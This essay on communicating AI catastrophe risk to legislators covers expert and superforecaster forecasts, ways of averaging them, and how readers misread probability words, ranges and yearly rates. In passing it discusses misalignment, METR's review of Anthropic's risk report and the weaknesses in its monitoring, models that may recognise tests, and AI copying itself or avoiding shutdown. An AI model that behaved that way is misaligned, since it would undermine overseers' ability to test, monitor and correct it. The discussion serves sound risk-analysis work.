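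An AI company might call a model "safe to the best of our current knowledge" instead of "safe". By analogy with the firearms results, legislators might believe both statements equally, even after a few sharp questions from the committee. The company would tell them more by reporting how often its tests miss unsafe models.

### Whether stated uncertainty costs trust

Experts may hide their uncertainty because they expect listeners to trust them less. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice and then forecast uncertain events. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure" than of confident ones, but they did not think less of advisers for giving a range or a probability, or for calling one outcome more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they were more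 likely to choose the one whose advice was uncertain.

People seem to object to doubts about the adviser's competence more than to uncertainty about the event. An adviser who says "I'm not sure" may not have done the work, while one who says "I put it at 70%" acknowledges that the forecast may fail but appears to have thought about it.

In *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern for facts. They ran five experiments on topics such as migration and global warming, with 5,780 people in total and one experiment on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly. Most of that fall came from uncertainty expressed in words rather than numbers.

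Admitting uncertainty therefore does not destroy trust in these ordinary cases. AI forecasts are a harder case because their uncertainty is much larger. An expert who puts the risk of catastrophe between 0.1% and 40% may seem to be saying that nobody knows, and neither paper shows how people respond to such a wide range.

Audiences may also react worse to disagreement between experts than to one expert's uncertainty. In the experiments Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed in *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication*, error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none on outcomes such as trust, while descriptions of scientists disagreeing tended to have negative effects. A presenter who fears this reaction may be tempted to report only an average, but that would hide the range of expert estimates of AI risk, which differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

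### AI experts and trained forecasters

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament that compared AI experts with "superforecasters", people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 was about 2%, while the AI experts' was 12%.

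The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed, to see whether discussion would help. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the concerned group, all experts in the field, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. These are odds of 1 to 4 and about 1 to 830, so a sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach the concerned group's position.

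Neither group moved much towards the other. The two groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The groups expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics' median probability that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within the next thousand years was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. These effects included major falls in population and very low well-being, as well as extinction. A legislator who hears only "0.12% against 20%" could wrongly conclude that the sceptics think AI is harmless. The comparison also exaggerates how far apart typical experts and superforecasters are, because the researchers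 picked people who disagreed.

A newer and larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, it asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the experts gave these probabilities, shown beside the median forecasts of four leading AI models from September:

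| Catastrophe by | Expert panel | Median of four AI models |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |

The panel's 5% for 2100 is between the 2022 superforecasters' 2% and the 2022 experts' 12%. So the figure that follows "experts say" can be quite different depending on which experts answered. The models' forecasts for 2050 also varied, from 1.5% to 7.5%.

Superforecasters have come to see AI as more important. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers from the panel's first and eighth surveys. Superforecasters' most common answer changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". The share of experts choosing "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. But most individuals barely changed their minds, with 74% of participants staying within one point of their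 original forecast.

### The forecasters' record

Since nobody can score forecasts of catastrophe yet, listeners might look at how well the same kinds of people have predicted AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Todd, a writer on AI who is also a member of the expert panel, included some of his own misses:

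| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a major open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |

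According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

The record is less one-sided for some other forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts with results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. That forecast was also too low, but the forecasters had clearly expected rapid progress.

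Todd's examples aren't independent, either. If AI improves faster than expected, forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue will all be too low. The errors are therefore evidence of one large misjudgment more than of several separate ones. Since Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, the article is better evidence about the direction of the errors than about their average size.

Superforecasters' poor record on AI progress is some reason to discount their views of AI risk, especially if those views assumed slow progress, but it is hard to say by how much. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the four AI models to suppose that AI capabilities after six months would be at the high end of what they expected. Their forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. If that is roughly right, surprise at the speed of AI progress explains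 very little of a gap between 0.12% and 20%. The rest comes from disagreement over whether powerful AI would be dangerous, which can't be resolved by looking at a mathematics score.

If no catastrophe happens by 2100, that would be weak evidence that the sceptics were right. They gave that outcome a probability of 99.88% and the concerned group gave it 80%, so the likelihood ratio in the sceptics' favour would be only about 1.25.

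### Averages that nobody believes

Suppose ten experts advise a legislature, and five put the risk of a catastrophe at 1% and five at 40%. The legislature's staff want one number for a briefing. They could calculate any of these:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean: add the ten probabilities and divide by ten | 20.5% |
| Geometric mean: multiply the ten probabilities and take the tenth root | 6.3% |
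| Geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability | 7.6% |

The first result is more than three times the second, and no expert holds any of these views. The median is no better, because with ten experts it falls halfway between the two camps, at 20.5%. An eleventh expert would move it to 1% or 40%, depending on which camp they joined.

The arithmetic mean suits a listener who thinks the two camps are equally likely to have the right probability. The geometric mean of the odds is consistent with Bayes' rule when everyone receives the same new evidence. If that evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4, the experts at 1% should move to 3.9% and those at 40% to 72.7%, which raises their arithmetic mean from 20.5% to 38%. But applying the ratio directly to the 20.5% gives 51%. With the geometric mean of the odds, the result is 25% whether the update comes before or after averaging.

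No choice of method will show a legislator why the experts disagree, though. The 1% group may expect AI progress to stall, or powerful AI to be easy to control. Testing these beliefs requires different evidence, but a legislator who is given only the 20.5% figure has no reason to look for either kind, and would see the same figure if ten experts had all said 20.5%.

Uncertainty within each expert's mind adds to the disagreement between experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that each accounted for roughly half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts. In terms of variance, the usual statistical measure of spread:

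total variance = average variance within experts + variance between experts' central estimates

A chart that shows only the spread of the experts' best guesses leaves out about half of the variation. The experts could all agree on a central estimate and still be very unsure of it.

Even researchers can confuse a division of opinion with a probability. One of the panel's questions described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what share of panellists would later say that each description fitted best. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as the chances of each scenario, then revised its report after readers objected, as comments on its *Introducing LEAP* record. A forecaster might answer 30% because they think there is a 30% chance that everyone will choose a scenario, or because they think 30% of the panel is sure to choose it whatever happens.

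### METR's review of a "low" risk

A short summary can also oversimplify the view of a single group of experts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The company rated this risk for its models as very low in February 2026 and as low in mid-July.

One of the main claims in Anthropic's report is that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims, two worded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Several modest pieces of evidence can justify a strong conclusion if they are independent. In an invented example that starts from even odds, four independent likelihood ratios of 3 would multiply to 81 and reduce the probability of misalignment to about 1%. If all four depended on the same assumption,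 such as that the models don't recognise tests, together they might be worth little more than a single ratio of 3, which would reduce the probability only to 25%. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

In October 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker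 than the public evidence suggested.

These judgments are compatible. A bank can be fairly sure that a ten-year-old won't rob it without knowing whether the child is honest. But the bank can no longer rely on this once the child grows up, and METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic likewise gets weaker as models become more capable.

Low confidence in the methods also means that the "low" rating should change a listener's own estimate less. If the methods would often rate a riskier model "low" too, the rating is weak evidence that the risk is low, like a pass on a safety test that most unsafe models also pass.

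Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled ways to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report test results, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the review under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". This is a fair one-line summary, and much better than "METR agrees risk is low", but someone who read only the heading would not learn that METR's agreement depended on the models' limits in July. They might apply that agreement to the next model, or attribute it to the safeguards.

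They also wouldn't know how much the reviewers had seen. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They assessed Anthropic's evidence without measuring the risk themselves, so a court or legislature shouldn't count the two ratings of "low" as independent. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

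Just over two weeks later, METR reached a similar conclusion about a different danger, that AI could speed up AI research and lead to catastrophe. This time Anthropic gave the reviewers extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both reviews could be summarized as "METR affirms risk is low", but a legislator who read that summary of each could easily miss the warning in the second.

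A two-sentence summary of the October review can avoid most of these problems: "METR's best guess is that the risk from misalignment was low in July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It is not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk."

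## Words, percentages, ranges and time spans

Even a careful summary of METR's review leaves readers to decide what a "low" risk is. One reader may think of 1 in 10 and another of 1 in a million. A number would remove that ambiguity, but people can react quite differently to a percentage, a "1 in X" figure, a range and a yearly rate, even when all four express the same estimate.

### Probability words

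Forensic experts who lack good statistics often describe the strength of their evidence with phrases from an official scale. *Juror comprehension of forensic expert testimony* (Eldridge, 2019) reviews experiments on how jurors understand these phrases. On average, participants ranked the phrases in about the right order, but they disagreed so widely about the strength of each one that the answers for different phrases overlapped. They hardly distinguished "weak" from "limited" support, or "strong" from "extremely strong". Showing people the whole scale may not resolve the disagreement, since the answers of 14 people who saw it in one small study still varied a great deal.

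A word can also sound stronger or weaker than the expert intends. Eldridge describes experiments by Thompson and colleagues (2018), who showed online participants pairs of statements and asked which was stronger evidence for the prosecution. Examiners often use "match" to mean only that two samples share some features, but participants thought it was about as strong as a 1 in 10 million chance of a coincidental match. They thought "identification", which many examiners consider the strongest possible conclusion, was no stronger than a 1 in 100,000 chance. Nobody has run this test on AI safety terms, but legislators could easily misread "passed" in the same way as "match", taking it to mean that a model is safe when testers mean only that it met one threshold.

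Ordinary probability words vary just as much in meaning. Juanchich (2020) notes that some people take "unlikely" to mean 5% and others 50%. People's interpretation also depends on the event being described. In a study that Eldridge cites, people gave "probable" a higher number when it described snow in the North Carolina mountains in December than in October.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, tries to solve this problem by giving each of seven phrases an official meaning. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested whether readers understand the phrases as the IPCC intends. They asked 223 volunteers to read sentences based on an IPCC report and estimate the probability its authors had in mind. Some participants saw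 only the words, and some could also look up the scale. For the rest, each sentence included a numerical range. The experiment covered four of the seven phrases:

| Phrase | Official meaning | Median reading, no range in the sentence | Median reading, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Over 99% | – | – |
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
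| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% | – | – |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1% | – | – |

A quarter of the participants thought "very likely" meant less than 70%. The low end of the scale matters more for AI, because most forecasts of an AI catastrophe are well below 50%. When no numerical range was given, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely" and more than three times the IPCC's maximum. Readers tended to interpret every phrase as closer to 50% than the IPCC intends. This makes a "very likely" climate threat seem less probable, but it would make a "very unlikely" AI catastrophe seem more probable.

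Double negatives may explain part of this result. Half the sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a second negative, as in the claim that storms were unlikely *not* to become more intense. Some readers probably lost track of which outcome the sentence described.

Negative wording can also change decisions directly. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when there was "some possibility" that it would help as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although a control group gave the two phrases the same probability. A witness could probably make an AI danger seem more or less pressing in the same way, by saying "there is some possibility that the model will sabotage its work" instead of "it is quite uncertain whether it will", or the reverse.

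### Scales that disagree

Official scales assign different ranges to the same words. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the standard for US intelligence reports, defines "very unlikely" as 5% to 20% and "likely" as 55% to 80%. NATO defines "likely" as 60% to 90%, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. A 12% risk is "very unlikely" in a US intelligence report but "unlikely" in an IPCC report.

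Anthropic's risk report calls severe, unnoticed misalignment "very unlikely". A reader using the IPCC scale would take that to mean a probability under 10%, while one using the intelligence scale could take it to mean a probability as high as 20%.

Scales made for climate or intelligence work also have too few words for very rare events. The IPCC's lowest phrase, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything under 1%. It would apply both to the sceptical forecasters' 0.12% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe and to a chance of 1 in 30 million, which is 36,000 times smaller.

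When a report replaces a number with words, readers can't recover the number. On one forensic scale, "strong support" covers likelihood ratios from 10,000 up to a million. *Current state* notes that guidance from the UK's forensic regulator explicitly prohibits inferring a likelihood ratio from the phrase.

### Putting the number beside the word

The simplest remedy is to print the number in the same sentence as the word. Wintle and colleagues tested this with 924 volunteers, who read statements from US intelligence reports. For each statement, the volunteers gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the writer meant, and a best estimate. The researchers measured the overlap between each reader's range and the official one. If the official range is 5% to 20% and a reader answers 1% to 15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of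 53%.

| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range |
|---|---|
| Words alone | 32% |
| Words, with a link to the scale | 39% |
| Words, with the range on hovering over them | 40% |
| Words, with the range in brackets | 66% |

Fewer than half of the people who had a link ever clicked on it. A glossary at the back of an AI risk report may therefore do little to help a busy legislator, even if its definitions are clear.

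Brackets helped less in the IPCC experiment, where they reduced the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. Wintle and colleagues suspect that the IPCC scale is confusing because its categories overlap. A 95% chance, for example, is both "likely" (over 66%) and "very likely". They also cite research in which readers' interpretations of the phrases shifted less towards 50% when the range gave both ends, such as "0–33%" instead of "under 33%".

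The benefit of adding numbers in brackets doesn't seem to depend on one language or country. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported that Budescu and a larger team later repeated the comparison with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries, and that the numbers again brought readers' interpretations closer to the official meanings.

Words can still be useful alongside numbers. *Making sense of uncertainty* (Dieckmann, 2012) found that laypeople comparing plans for managing the environment grasped the general idea of uncertainty more easily from labels such as "high" or "low", but answered questions about specific outcomes better with numerical ranges. However, some people gave the labels too much weight and made choices that conflicted with their own values.

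The order of the number and the words may also matter. Eldridge cites a study in which people understood an estimate more accurately when the number came first, as in "20% likelihood (unlikely)". *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* recommends the same order for likelihood ratios. AI forecasts use the same words and percentages as these studies, so putting the number first will probably help there too, at least for probabilities that aren't extremely small.

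### Percentages and "1 in X"

With very small probabilities, the form of the question can change the answer enormously. Alongside the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, Karger and colleagues surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave their probabilities of human extinction as percentages. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample completed the phrase "1 in X" instead. They first saw ten examples of known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. The median answers were:

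| Event by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The answers for AI differ by a factor of 600,000. Someone could quote the first answer to argue that the public is worried about AI, or the second to argue that it isn't.

The follow-up changed two things at once, the format of the answer and the examples people saw, so it can't show which of them mattered. Commenters on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about this, and one proposed testing it by showing the same examples as percentages, with 0.0003% for lightning.

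A plausible explanation is that most people had no number in mind, thought extinction was possible but very unlikely, and looked for a figure that seemed suitably small. That figure was about 2% on a percentage scale, but one in many millions alongside examples such as lightning deaths and future presidents. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that such probabilities have no natural upper or lower limits, so respondents could not tell from the question that they were far off.

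A member of the institute's staff thought experts' forecasts would change less than the public's, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. That seems reasonable, but even a thousandth of the public's shift would be a factor of 600, which is more than the gap between the concerned and sceptical groups. Researchers could settle this by randomly assigning experts to the two formats.

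The surveys also measured how people produce probabilities, which may differ from how they read them. The most relevant evidence on how people read them comes from forensic statistics. Eldridge reports that some participants in Thompson and colleagues' 2018 experiments thought a random match probability of 1 in 10 was stronger evidence than one of 1 in 100,000. The 1 in 100,000 figure is actually stronger, because a rarer profile points more strongly to the suspect.

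Legislators might make the same mistake with AI risks and think a system that fails once in 10 million tasks is more dangerous than one that fails once in 100,000. They may be less likely to make it than the participants, who had to take the extra step of working out that a rarer match is stronger evidence. But a presenter can avoid the problem with no downside by using the same denominator for both systems, such as "100 failures in 10 million tasks" and "1 failure in 10 million tasks".

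Using the same denominator also prevents ratio bias. Eldridge describes research in which people thought a 1 in 19 chance was smaller than an equal chance of 10 in 190, perhaps because they focused on the 1 and the 10. A picture of the ratio removed the effect. For AI-caused extinction by 2100, the tournament's superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.38%, and its AI experts gave 3%. "About 4 in 1,000" and "30 in 1,000" are easier to compare fairly than "1 in 263" and "3 in 100".

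### What readers see in a range

An expert who says "1% to 20%" admits a lot of uncertainty but doesn't say which values in the range are most plausible, so readers have to decide for themselves. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) found in three studies that people differ substantially in how they think the values are distributed, whether the range describes a probability or an outcome.

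Suppose the expert's best estimate is 3%, but the committee hears only the range. Its members could come away with very different numbers:

| What the member assumes | Risk the member remembers |
|---|---|
| The truth is at the low end | 1% |
| All values are equally likely | 10.5%, the average |
| The truth is at the high end | 20% |

Skill with numbers only partly protects people from misreading a range. In *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, highly numerate participants made more accurate estimates overall but were more prone to assume that all values in a range were about equally likely. In this example, where the expert's estimate is 3 and the range is 1 to 20, that assumption more than triples the estimate because most of the numbers in the range are far above 3. The error is largest when a range is wide and starts near zero, as ranges for AI catastrophe often do.

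*Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which what people wanted to believe influenced how they interpreted an ambiguous range. If a witness gives a range of 1% to 20%, a legislator who favours regulating AI may therefore remember 20% and an opponent 1%, and both can quote the witness accurately.

Leaving out the range would hide real uncertainty, and readers do use the range when they have it. When Budescu and colleagues gave participants narrower ranges for "likely", the participants' own ranges shrank from 32 percentage points to 19. Budescu (2016) later advised the IPCC to let authors narrow the standard range whenever their data allow it, for example to "Likely (65%–75%)".

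An expert would do better to give the best estimate first and then explain the range. A statement such as "My best estimate is 3%, and I find values near 3% much more plausible than values near 20%" makes it harder for readers to settle on the number they prefer. The expert should also say whether the range reflects one person's doubt, the spread of opinion among experts, or chance variation in a test, because a legislator would have good reason to treat these differently.

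This openness may have a small drawback. Eldridge mentions research on contaminated water in which listeners thought speakers who gave a range of probabilities were more honest but less competent. The speakers represented the US Environmental Protection Agency, so some of the reaction may have been distrust of government.

### From a yearly risk to a ten-year risk

A risk sounds much smaller when stated per year than per decade. A court dispute in 2026, for example, involved a risk figure of 1% to 3% a year. To convert a yearly risk to a longer period, let *p* be the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it hasn't happened already. If *p* stays the same, the chance of getting through *n* years safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as it was for *n* safety tests in a row. The chance that the catastrophe happens at some point in those years is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

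At 3% a year, the ten-year risk is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. The same formula gives:

| Period | At 1% a year | At 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 in 36,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
| One year | 1% | 3% |
| A four-year presidential term | 4% | 11% |
| Ten years | 10% | 26% |
| Fifty years | 39% | 78% |

On the IPCC scale, a catastrophe with a constant 3% yearly risk is "very unlikely" this year, "unlikely" in the next ten years and "likely" in the next fifty. All three statements are correct, so a lobbyist on either side could cite whichever suits their case.

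Few listeners will do the conversion themselves. In an experiment that Eldridge describes, participants had to calculate from an expert's testimony how many people in a city of 500,000 would have hair like the sample. Although this required only multiplication, fewer than half got the easiest version right, and about a quarter got a harder version right. Adding up the yearly risks is reasonably accurate for short periods, giving 30% instead of 26% over ten years, but over fifty years it gives an impossible 150%.

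Forecasts for different periods are also easy to compare wrongly. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, which is about 0.07% a year if spread evenly over 74 years. A constant risk of 1% to 3% a year would reach 52% to 90% by 2100, even though it sounds less worrying than 5%.

The weakness of all these conversions is that they assume a constant yearly risk. A risk of 1% a year for five years, followed by 5% a year for five years, adds up to about 26% over the decade, as does a steady 3% a year. But a legislature would have time to act before most of the danger arrived only in the first case.

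Experts can reveal the pattern by giving forecasts for several dates. The panel's median forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 imply a yearly risk of about 0.09% between 2030 and 2050 and 0.06% after that, which is fairly steady. The medians from the four AI models imply about 0.29% and then 0.14%, so the danger would be greatest before 2050. (A series of medians need not match any single forecaster's view, so these rates are only rough.)

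Compounding a constant annual risk can also go wrong when experts are unsure whether there is any danger. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 50% chance that advanced AI is harmless and a 50% chance that it poses a 4% risk every year. The risk in the first year is half of 4%, or 2%. Compounding 2% gives 18% over ten years and 64% over fifty. But 64% can't be right, because the expert thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is harmless. The correct figures are 17% and 44%.

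The formula fails here because each safe year is evidence that AI is harmless, so the expert's estimate of the yearly risk should fall. After ten safe years the estimate would be about 1.6%, and after fifty about 0.5%. This matters for AI because much of the disagreement among forecasters is about whether powerful AI would be dangerous at all. For a ten-year forecast the error is small, but anyone who extends a yearly figure to 2100 should first ask the expert whether it was meant to apply for that long.

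### What a readable estimate contains

To be understood, an AI risk estimate needs to state the event, the period, the conditions, and the probability in both numbers and words. An example with invented figures is, "If no new laws restrict AI development, there is about a 3% chance (very unlikely, on the IPCC scale) that AI will cause more than a million deaths between January 2027 and December 2036."

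The event needs a threshold because people can't agree on the probability of something they define differently. Budescu and colleagues cite an IPCC sentence about a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation. Readers may disagree about what counts as large or abrupt as well as about the probability. "AI catastrophe" is at least as vague, since it can mean a million deaths or the end of humanity.

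Exact dates are safer than "within ten years", which will mean a different period to a legislator who reads the report in 2029. Even familiar forecasts can be unclear about time. Eldridge cites an example from Gigerenzer and colleagues: a "30% probability of rain tomorrow" could mean rain for 30% of the day, in 30% of the area, or on 30% of the days with that forecast.

The conditions behind a forecast matter most to the people who can change them. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 20% without a proposed law and 2% with it, and thinks the law has an even chance of passing. The expert's overall forecast is then 11%, the average of the two. That may be the right number for an insurer, but a legislator deciding how to vote on the law needs the 20% and the 2%.

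## Whether to give a probability for an unprecedented AI catastrophe

Some critics think legislators shouldn't use probabilities of AI catastrophe at all, however clearly experts state them, because no such catastrophe has ever happened.

The argument reached a wide audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that researchers at both companies privately feared a catastrophe. His post had 156 million views, according to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that the belief was sincere, and personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give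 a sensible estimate".

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, dismissed Hubinger's 10% estimate as "a hunch with a percent sign". The article also misreported the estimate's time frame as "by 2030" instead of "within the next decade". If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% risk by the end of 2030 implies about 22% over ten years, so the error roughly doubled the estimate.

### The case against a number

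Shendruk draws on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). They object to governments using forecasts of extinction, but not to researchers making them as an academic exercise or, in principle, to giving probabilities for unique events. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a trusted model or personal judgment, and that all of these fail for AI.

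Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the past records of similar drivers. Choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which is still accurate enough for setting a premium. To estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, forecasters have compared it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these comparisons bears on whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

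A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid because they have observed thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls as size rises, and can work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. There is no equivalent model for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power would match a human brain, but those estimates don't cover the risk of losing control of AI.

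The remaining basis for a probability is judgment, which the essay calls "feelings dressed up as numbers". After months of argument in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 still ranged from 0.25% to 12%. In their written reasons, the experts speculated about how AI might behave and used hardly any quantitative models.

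Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good track record does little to show whose estimates of very unlikely events to trust. One forecaster always gives the true probability of an event. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around 100 million forecasts to tell the two apart with one common scoring rule, and a trillion with another.

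This overstates the difficulty, because a tester could choose only rare events. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, the 1% is probably too high, by the same arithmetic that applies to 300 safety tests without a failure. A tester could therefore identify the cautious forecaster with a few hundred such questions. But the test would measure skill at forecasting rare events in general, so it would not answer the essay's other objection, that AI is too unlike those events.

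Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low because they think those who want to restrict AI carry the burden of proof. But most of the forecasters in Todd's comparison underestimated AI progress, so a legislator shouldn't assume that all the errors are overestimates.

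### Justifying a costly law

Even an accurate forecast might not be enough to justify government restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a law stops companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, the people who lose out are entitled to an explanation, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% doesn't give them one.

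That demand is sound, but it applies equally to a law defended in words rather than numbers. It also applies to inaction, because a government that leaves AI unrestricted exposes everyone to whatever risk there is, on the controversial belief that the risk is small. Forecasts cannot settle whether restriction carries a heavier burden of proof than exposure to danger, because that is a question of political principle.

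The essay is most persuasive on how people use a forecaster's number once it is public. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, once called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Others multiply a change in the probability by the number of people alive. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman, a fellow mathematician, thinks research that cut the probability of extinction by 0.1% would be worth doing, since it would save over eight million lives in expectation. The multiplication is right, but the 0.1% is assumed. If the research cut the risk by one in a million instead, the expected saving would be about 8,000 lives.

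In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor repeated that such probabilities lack "meaningful epistemic foundations". They added that it is uncertain whether a policy would raise or lower the risk. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands, for example, might make a catastrophe more likely. They prefer measures that help whatever the risk turns out to be, such as incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

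Their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), calls advanced AI transformative and says its capabilities will probably keep improving quickly. It argues for measuring how close AI is to automating AI research, which would give an early warning of larger effects. Its four theses do not include a probability of catastrophe.

### What a refusal leaves in place

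Those who favour giving a probability reply that people who decline to state one still act on one. In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success of the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", as Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount. The person who wrote that phrase expected readers to take it to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable.

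AI warnings can have the same defect. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Narayanan and Kapoor also imply an estimate when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate the risk well, it is hard to see how they can be confident about whether a restriction would raise or lower it.

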